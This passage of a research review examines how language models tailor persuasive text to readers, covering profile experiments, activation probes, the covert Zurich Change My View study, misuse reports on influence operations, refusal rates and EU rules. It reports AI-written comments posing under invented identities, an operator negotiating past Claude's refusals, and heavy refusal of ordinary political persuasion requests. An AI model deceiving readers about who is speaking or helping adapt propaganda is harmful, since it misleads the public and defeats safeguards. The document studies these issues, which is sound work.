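The paper concludes that inaccurate profiles have little effect, which would contrast with the penalty for mismatched messages found in human readers. That fits DeepSeek's average, which rose slightly from 4.47 to 4.56. But Qwen's average fell from 4.05 to 3.74, entirely because of everyday requests, where the wrong profile lowered its score more (1.10 points) than the correct one raised it (0.97). Averaging over the three kinds of conversation hides this penalty.

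In debates, even the wrong profile helped a little. For DeepSeek, it produced a gain of 0.36 points, about a third of the 1.06-point gain from the correct profile. Planning around any profile may improve an argument. If so, the 18% gain overstates the value of knowing the client.

The researchers also trained a small model to predict the profile from the conversation. Its predictions raised DeepSeek's average score from 4.47 to 5.05, which is 70% of the gain from the true profile. In counselling, DeepSeek scored higher with the predicted profile (5.64) than with the true one (5.50). This difference may be due to chance, or a few relevant predictions may be more useful than a long, accurate description.

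The study's main weakness is that DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients, judged the conversations and helped write the profiles. A client with the profile "results-oriented" behaves the way DeepSeek portrays such a person. A persuading model given the same phrase might do well just by talking about results, and the judge might well reward the match. These effects could therefore produce the 18% gain.

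Checks against real people give only moderate support. Five people wrote profiles of themselves and had 50 debates with a model, and simulated clients with the same profiles had matching debates. The judged effects on the real people and on the simulated clients had a correlation of 0.45. In another check, the simulated client rewrote the last reply in real Reddit debates, and the judge scored the result. When a debate that had changed the user's mind was paired with one that hadn't, the successful debate scored higher 66.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% without a profile and 50% by chance.

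### Predicting which argument will convince a reader

A more direct test is to ask a model how a real person responded to an argument. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, did this with political debates from the now-closed site debate.org. Its users had voted on which side argued better, and on which side they agreed with before and after the debate. Many had also given their age, gender and other details.

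In 60.5% of debates, GPT-4 correctly identified the side that most voters thought had argued better. Individual voters agreed with the majority about as often (60.7%). The researchers then gave models a voter's details and asked which side that person agreed with after the debate. On 751 votes about abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty, GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for crowdworkers. Random guessing among "for", "against" and "tie" would be right a third of the time.

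These scores are weak evidence about persuasion, because most people presumably leave a debate with the opinion they brought to it. A model can often predict a religious voter's opinion on abortion without the arguments, because religious voters tend to oppose it. The models were also poor at predicting people's opinions before the debate, scoring 41% to 43%. A conventional program trained on votes from the same site scored 58%, although it seems to have had more information about each voter's political views.

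Testing whether a model can predict persuasion requires data on who changed their mind. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses data from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. A model selects relevant parts of a user's history, summarises them as a profile and predicts whether a comment will change that user's view. The most useful profile depended on the discussion and on which model made the prediction. This suggests that a fixed label such as "high in openness" poorly summarises what will convince someone.

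### Probes of what a model represents about its user

Researchers can also look inside the model for information about the reader. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict something, such as whether the user is a man or a woman.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations involving users of a given age, gender, education or social class. The best probes identified these attributes correctly in 94% to 98% of conversations not used in training. They also built a dashboard that shows users the model's apparent picture of them and lets them change it. In a later abstract, *What Kind of User Are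 You?*, the same group reports similar findings for several open models.

To test whether this information affects the answers, the researchers shifted the activations towards one group or another as the model wrote. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then correctly matched answers to groups 93% to 100% of the time. Some changes had practical consequences. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights, but it said there were no direct flights after the researchers shifted its activations towards low social class.

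This experiment shows that the shift can change an answer, but it doesn't show how much the model uses the same information in ordinary conversations. The researchers chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the attribute, and they made the shift strong enough to have a visible effect.

The probes' accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same attributes from short sequences of words in the conversations, without using the model's activations. This method was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. Because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes, the probes might have picked up only the telltale words. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal picture of the user.

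*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and inferred user attributes in three open models. Probes trained on prompts that began with a sentence about the user scored 0.98 to 0.99 (where 1 is perfect) on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations without an added sentence. Probes trained on conversations without the sentence scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that kind of conversation. The labels for those conversations were the model's own answers when asked about the user, which may not have been true.

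A model's activations therefore seem to differ depending on whether it is told a reader's trait or infers it. An audit prompt that mentions "a high level of neuroticism" may not show how the model would treat someone who merely sounds anxious. However, the first set of probes may also have failed because they had learned to recognise the format of the added sentence.

### Probes of persuasion in dialogue

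Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to recognise, in persuasive conversations, whether the listener was persuaded, what personality the listener had, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the tests included real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

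In the charity conversations, the probe for success worked best around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate, so it was mostly detecting a decision rather than predicting one. The personality probes did slightly better than two prompted models on extraversion, but worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

The personality probes may also have been detecting mood, because in one conversation their estimates changed faster than a lasting trait should. Estimated neuroticism fell to its minimum when the person agreed to donate, and estimated agreeableness dropped sharply when they asked a clarifying question.

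The probes found one link between personality and type of appeal. More extraverted listeners tended to hear more emotional appeals, both in the charity conversations and in a set of model-written ones. Jaipersaud and colleagues advise caution because extraversion was hard to predict from the text.

More importantly, the model they probed hadn't written any of these conversations, so the study shows what a model represents when it reads someone else's attempt at persuasion. To find out whether a model uses similar information to choose its own words, researchers would need to probe it while it persuades, then alter the activations and check whether its appeals change.

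### Readers whose traits nobody states

Models can respond to hints about a reader, not just explicit labels. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compares film recommendations from five fairly small models in neutral conversations and in versions that contained hints, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang "no cap" or a question about playground games. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models. Hints that the user was white changed them in none, possibly because the models' default recommendations already suit white users.

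The researchers measured how far each set of hints moved the model's activations. In the clearest cases, larger movements correlated with larger changes in the recommendations (up to 0.87). In three of the models, they then removed the part of the activations associated with a hint. This could suppress the hint's effect on the recommendations, often more successfully than telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse.

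The hints therefore affect the answers through activity that researchers can locate and remove, but that activity doesn't have to represent the user's race or age. "Kwanzaa" is associated with Black culture, so the model could echo that hint, as it can echo a label, by suggesting films about Black characters without inferring anything about who was asking.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the findings depend on the kind of hint a model gets about the user. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. The requests signalled the user's race or gender through a label, a first name or an earlier conversation, or signalled race through dialect.

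For each kind of signal, the researchers measured how the answers changed from those given with no signal, then checked whether different signals for the same race changed the same answers:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other signals | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other signals | 0.49 |

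The type of signal mattered more than the race it indicated. The same type of signal for Black and white users produced very similar changes (a correlation of 0.98), while different types for the same race produced less similar ones (0.66). If the models had a stable picture of a "Black user", the correlations between different types should also be high. Part of the difference is due to format, since adding any name or conversation to a request may alter the answer. Still, a model that writes one way to "a female coworker" may write differently to "Emily".

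In real conversations, models often fail to work out who the user is. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large model, to infer people's attributes from their chatbot conversations. It beat a program that always gives the most common answer, but only for gender and English proficiency. For gender, it scored 58.6 out of 100, compared with 49.8 for that program. Probes of two smaller models also performed poorly.

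The researchers then added questions about salaries and other serious matters to the conversations. The earlier topic of conversation affected the advice more than the user's demographic group. For example, the salaries Google's Gemma 3 recommended differed by an average of $1,483 between two users with the same group and topic, $1,508 when only the group differed, and $1,677 when only the topic differed. Earlier talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of job hunting lowered it. Young people talk about job hunting more often, so they may get lower figures even if the model has not inferred their age.

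Newer models can adapt to particular individuals. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, report that models including Claude Sonnet 5 may be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests if they recognise the user as a known AI researcher. They can recognise the person from an e-mail address or even from writing style. Like the studies of films and salaries, this one concerns how models treat the user, not how they persuade.

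### Weighing the explanations

Echoing probably accounts for some of the changes, especially when the prompt names a personality trait. When GPT-4.1 wrote life stories from personality profiles, the stories became more emotional even though they were not meant to persuade. But when Qwen adapted a fact-check for neurotic readers, it did not use the most obvious anxiety words, which is hard to explain if the label alone brings them in. The carbon tax arguments also go beyond echoing, since mentioning grocery bills for single mothers does more than restate the label "female".

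Stereotypes explain the differences by gender better. The wording presents women as warm and men as practical, even when the prompt doesn't ask for a message aimed at women or men. Models could learn this wording from ordinary writing, without any data on whether it persuades anyone.

There is less evidence that models predict what will move a reader. Models given a correct profile are better at influencing simulated clients, but those clients are acting out the same profile. In the largest experiments with real people, tailoring has had little or no reliable effect. Prediction may improve as models do, and GPT-4's results from 2024 are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do. A useful test would involve a reader who doesn't fit the stereotype, such as an anxious person who has said that alarming messages make them stop reading. A model that predicts this reader's response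 should write more calmly, while one that echoes the label or follows the stereotype would be more likely to write an alarming message anyway.

The unexpected drop in words such as "think" and "know" for open readers doesn't fit the prediction explanation well, because earlier psychology research suggests that such words should appeal to them. An echo could lower their share by adding other words, such as "explore" and "imagine". But if 36 words of a 300-word message were cognitive words (12%), lowering that share by the reported 1.76 percentage points without removing any would take about 50 extra words. A stereotype of open people as artistic and dreamy is a more natural explanation, and would also fit GPT-4's arty smartwatch advertisement for open readers. However, the drop may be due to chance.

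## Use at scale, safeguards and law

A persuasive note to one sibling affects one person. A campaign could send a million people messages written for their age, religion or fears, and most of the concern about tailoring is about that kind of use. The risk is a chain of five links:

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The sender knows or can guess something relevant about the readers | Good for recorded facts, mixed for guesses |
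| A model can write many versions cheaply | Strong |
| Each version reaches its intended readers | Weak for covert operations, stronger for paid advertising |
| The tailored version moves them more than a generic one would | Mixed, with gains from none to small |
| Other people don't see it and can't object | Plausible, but hardly anyone has measured it |

If any of the first four links fails, tailoring the text has no advantage over sending everyone the same one. The last link makes false or contradictory claims harder to catch, but it isn't necessary for persuasion.

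Voter files and customer databases hold many recorded facts about people, which are more dependable than guesses. In the tests described earlier, a large model did better than a trivial rule only when inferring gender and English proficiency from people's chatbot conversations. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to tailoring at scale, since GPT-4 wrote individual political arguments for thousands of people in real time in an experiment published in 2024.

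### Small effects and large audiences

A small average effect can matter if enough people read the message:

extra people persuaded = audience × share who read it × extra share persuaded by tailoring

Suppose a campaign has a million people on its list, and a tailored message changes the decisions of 0.5% more of its readers than a generic one would. If everybody reads it, tailoring gains 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 people, which could decide a close local election. If only 2% read it, the gain is 100 people. If about 40% of the effect lasts a month, as it did in the conversations with GPT-4o, that gain of 100 falls to about 40.

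The 0.5% is only an assumption. In the largest experiments on conversations, tailoring added 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is a different quantity. An average shift of that size could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable and nobody changed a decision, or that a few people changed their minds completely. Where the readers live also matters, since 5,000 people spread evenly over Malaysia's 222 constituencies would be only about 23 in each.

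Participants in experiments are paid to read persuasive messages, so the results don't show how many people the messages would reach in a real campaign. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with standard campaign methods, considering separately whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Once people were exposed, the chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting people's attention, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But traditional methods were much easier to scale up. These figures are for chatbots in general and don't isolate the effect of tailoring.

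Repeated messages could have a larger or smaller total effect than the sum of their individual effects. Twenty messages are unlikely to have twenty times the effect of one, because the people who are easiest to persuade will already have changed their minds and others will get annoyed. Opposing campaigns can also tailor their messages, which may offset some of the effect. But a message that people see for years may gradually persuade them, and an experiment with a single message can't detect that.

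### The Change My View experiment

The best-known field test of tailored text was run without its participants' knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The team described its early results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Some replies responded only to the post. Others were tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained to imitate comments that had succeeded on the forum.

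Posters who change their view can award a "delta" to the comment responsible.

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Imitating successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Comments by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The experiment covered 478 posts. If the three groups were about the same size, tailored replies earned roughly two more deltas than generic ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +10 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show a benefit from tailoring, but it doesn't rule out a large one either. Replies that imitated successful comments did worse than generic ones, but a different model wrote them, so their style may not be the reason.

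The AI's lead over ordinary users is much larger, but it doesn't measure persuasive wording alone, because the accounts could invent a life story to suit the argument, which an honest user can't do. The posters had also asked to be challenged, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted. The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped more than half because they were later deleted.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the false identities, which included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for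 harm. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but described the risks as minimal.

Critics disagreed about the risks. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, said people may stop trusting that they are arguing with a person, which would defeat the purpose of the forum. No individual reader would report this harm. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret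 AI experiment*.

The team wrote that no user had ever raised the suspicion that AI was behind the comments. Reddit, however, removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, although the order of events is unclear. Readers may fail to notice covert persuasion that a platform can detect from how the accounts behave.

### The wording of the Reddit comments

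With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of 1,532 of the AI's comments, more than the abstract covers. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used Llama 3.3 to label the persuasive moves in each comment. According to its labels, 93% of the comments contained disagreement or correction, 73% contained some agreement or concession, 75% appealed to outside sources, 65% appealed to personal experience, and only 4% claimed formal credentials. Earlier research on the forum found that most counter-arguments written by people made no claim to authority. That comparison relies on other studies, and Jaidka and Ahmed call for a direct one with people's comments from the same threads.

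If the label for personal experience is right, about two thirds of the comments relied on experiences that nobody had. Some labels seem to have been applied too loosely, though. Jaidka and Ahmed report that 46% of the comments targeted the other person's identity, but their examples include "Teenagers" and "American tourists", which were groups under discussion and didn't necessarily include that person. They also name confirmation bias (here, dismissing contrary evidence) as one of the most common mental shortcuts in the comments, although it ranks fifth of eight in their table, at 24%.

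The archive doesn't record which comments were tailored, so nobody can use it to find out whether knowing the poster's age or politics changed the wording.

### Influence operations

AI companies publish reports on people who have misused their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts for clients in several countries. The service used Claude to give each account a consistent political personality and to determine when it should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral.

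The table summarises four later cases. The first two are from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the third from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and the fourth from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | How the operators adapted the material | What is known about reach |
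|---|---|---|
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Used census and electoral data to target voters by constituency on race, religion and royalty | About 1,000 fake accounts; no evidence of spread to real communities |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Wrote simple, "hot and aggressive" stories for rural people with limited literacy | Videos on several channels; no evidence of a wider audience |
| Chinese campaign about American data centres | Posed as Americans from various backgrounds who were worried about electricity bills | Little or no engagement with most posts |
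| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | Posted in English and German, and hid signs of a Russian author | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels |

These cases are good evidence that people use models to adapt propaganda to an audience. The man behind the Bangladeshi operation used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Anthropic also describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, with the tone changed for different regions.

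The reports contain no evidence that the adaptation persuaded anyone. Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which tracks how far material spreads from the accounts that first posted it, not whether it changes opinions. The scale is also a rough measure of spread. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, above the Malaysian one in Category Two, despite finding no sign of a wider audience for either. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed engagement in the millions, but Anthropic couldn't verify these figures, and the platform let its users order artificial views.

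An established audience seems to matter more than access to a model. Anthropic found four people using Claude to write and edit material for Russian state media, including Spanish articles for Latin America and Russian ones for Moldova. These outlets already had readers and viewers, and at least one text was broadcast. OpenAI similarly concludes that ChatGPT was only a supporting tool in the Russian think-tank campaign, which also relied on a website full of copied academic articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes combining AI with websites and social media accounts as typical.

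The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and WDBO, an American radio station, counts nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report. Each company sees only what happens on its own models. OpenAI notes that China's strategy favours Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where American companies can't monitor them. More successful operations may be harder to find, so the small audiences in these reports don't prove that all such operations fail.

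### Commercial tailoring

Advertisers can pay platforms to show people their messages. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the content and advertisements they see, starting that December in most countries. This connects personal data to the delivery of messages more directly than any of the covert operations did. It does not mean that a model rewrites each advertisement for its reader, or that such rewriting would raise sales.

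Advertisers can measure sales, but it is hard to tell whether the wording caused a difference when a platform shows each version of an ad to a different mix of people, as the dispute over the Facebook campaigns showed. Advertisers also have little reason to publish their results. The public evidence on commercial tailoring therefore still comes mostly from academic experiments.

### Vulnerable readers and good causes

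Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues are particularly worried about readers high in neuroticism. They cite research showing that such people react more strongly to negative stimuli and have more health problems, including heart trouble. They urge caution in journalism, media and entertainment. They are less worried about using words about achievement to motivate conscientious people, as long as those people know this is being done.

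The audit provides little support for the concern about neurotic readers, though the concern is reasonable. The researchers didn't test the messages on readers, and even the models with a significant difference used, on average, only about four more anxiety words per 1,000 for neurotic readers than for calm ones. The research on heart trouble is about people prone to distress, not the effects of reading a few more anxiety words. A greater danger, which a word count could easily miss, is a sender who deliberately and repeatedly sends alarming claims to anxious people.

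Knowledge about readers can also be used to help them. A clinic that knows a patient is anxious can explain exactly what will happen during a scan, and a health service can write more simply for people who have trouble reading. *Can AI Change Your View?* acknowledges such uses and cites research on pro-vaccination messages and on conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

The small effects of tailoring are as much a reason to doubt its benefits as its harms. In the more successful of the two donation experiments described earlier, a tailored appeal raised about a quarter of a cent more per reader than a generic one. A million recipients would give about $2,600 more, but only if they all read the appeal and behaved like participants who had just received a 10-cent bonus. This could still be worthwhile for a charity, since writing the extra versions costs almost nothing.

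### Where tailoring becomes manipulation

Hardly anyone objects to all tailoring, so critics need a way to tell which kinds are manipulative. Jaidka and Ahmed define manipulation as the systematic use of mental shortcuts, such as judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. This definition captures something important, but it also covers much ordinary persuasion, such as a cancer charity telling one patient's vivid story.

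Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues put more weight on whether readers know about the tailoring and whose purposes it serves. They think technology should use people's individuality to help them realise their potential, not to serve the unethical aims of third parties. This principle works well in a clinic but less well in an election, where each side believes it is serving the voter.

Judging a message by its accuracy and judging it by why it should work on its audience can give different answers. Suppose a burglar alarm company sends a true but frightening crime statistic only to people it has identified as anxious. The message is accurate and gives them a real reason to consider an alarm. But it looks manipulative by the second standard, because the company chose them for being likely to panic, not for living where burglaries are common. Telling them how they were selected would help,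 though it might not undo the fear.

The false identities on Change My View are an easier case because they deceived people about who was speaking. Tailoring doesn't require deception, and a generic reply that began with an invented trauma would be just as dishonest.

### When models refuse

Models sometimes refuse to write persuasive text. In the 2024 personality audit, they completed 9,171 of 11,400 tasks, or 80%. The researchers counted a task as completed even if the model first refused and then provided arguments in the same answer. Anthropic's and Meta's models refused most often, and one small Qwen model refused at a similar rate. Every prompt combined persuasion, a personality trait and a topic such as abortion or the death penalty, so it is unclear from the audit which of these led to the refusals.

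Pauli and colleagues found no refusals when they asked for personal messages. Political arguments aimed at women or men were another matter:

| Model | Refused, for women | Refused, for men | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% | 43.0% |

GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, refused none of these requests, so the company probably made the change deliberately. Every prompt specified an audience, so it is unclear whether the models refused because of the politics or the targeting. The audience must have mattered somewhat, at least for GPT-5, because chance would rarely produce a gap in refusals as large as the one between women and men. The gap is also an odd side effect for a safeguard, since somebody campaigning among women would get less help than somebody campaigning among men.

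Refusals are easy to get around. When Claude refused parts of the Malaysian operation, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued building. The DeepSeek and Qwen models in the 2026 audit refused no requests, and anyone with enough computing power can run them privately. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, which suggests that the wider effort didn't depend on ChatGPT.

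### Disclosure and auditing

Labeling the comments on Change My View as AI-written would have exposed their invented biographies. The sender would also have to disclose the tailoring and the information behind it for readers to know that a comment was written with their age and politics in mind, or that somebody else received a different argument.

Disclosure has other limits. People who run covert operations won't label their posts, and the forum's existing rule did not stop the Zurich team. Knowing about the tailoring may not protect readers either. In the small experiment that measured heart rate and pupil size, disclosure lowered the model's ratings but had no clear effect on its influence. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure needs to be combined with independent audits of how AI systems build credibility.

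Before a model's release, auditors can use paired prompts like those described earlier to see how it treats different readers. To study tailoring in a running campaign, they would need every version of each message, its intended audience, the personal information used and the number of recipients. The Reddit archive shows what happens when such records are incomplete. With complete records, a journalist could compare the arguments written for women and men. Guessing from the text alone whether a message is persuasive or tailored is much less reliable.

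AI companies can sometimes act earlier than platforms, because they may see an operation while its organisers are still building it. This gives them a good view of misuse, but outsiders depend on what the companies decide to publish.

### European law

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when two strict conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or actually distort it, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it does not mention an anxious personality.

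According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so most tailored messages are legal. The ban covers harm to groups, but its requirement of significant harm is hard to apply to a campaign that influences a million people very slightly. A regulator would need evidence of effects, which the threat reports lack.

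The Act also contains transparency duties, originally due to apply from August 2026. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception could cover a good deal of campaign material that a model drafts and a person approves.

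The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, deals with tailoring more directly. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies the sponsor and shows whether the advertisement was targeted. Online, a sponsor may use personal data to target people only if the data came from them and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. A paid campaign could not legally target people by guessing their ethnicity and politics from old posts, as the Zurich team did.

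Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU, which removed an important channel for microtargeting there. The regulation doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Fake accounts imitate that kind of speech, so enforcing the rules against them depends on finding out who is behind the posts.

### Company policies

OpenAI's usage policies, as Jaidka and Ahmed summarise them, restrict disinformation and fake online engagement, and require disclosure when people are dealing with an automated system. The first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, also listed persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomous models. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of Change My View discussions, an approach Retraction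 Watch contrasts with the live experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out capabilities that call for extra precautions. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind's approach relies more on testing what a model can do, while OpenAI's relies more on catching people who misuse it. A test for severe harm would probably miss differences as small as a warmer greeting for women or one more anxious word for a neurotic reader.
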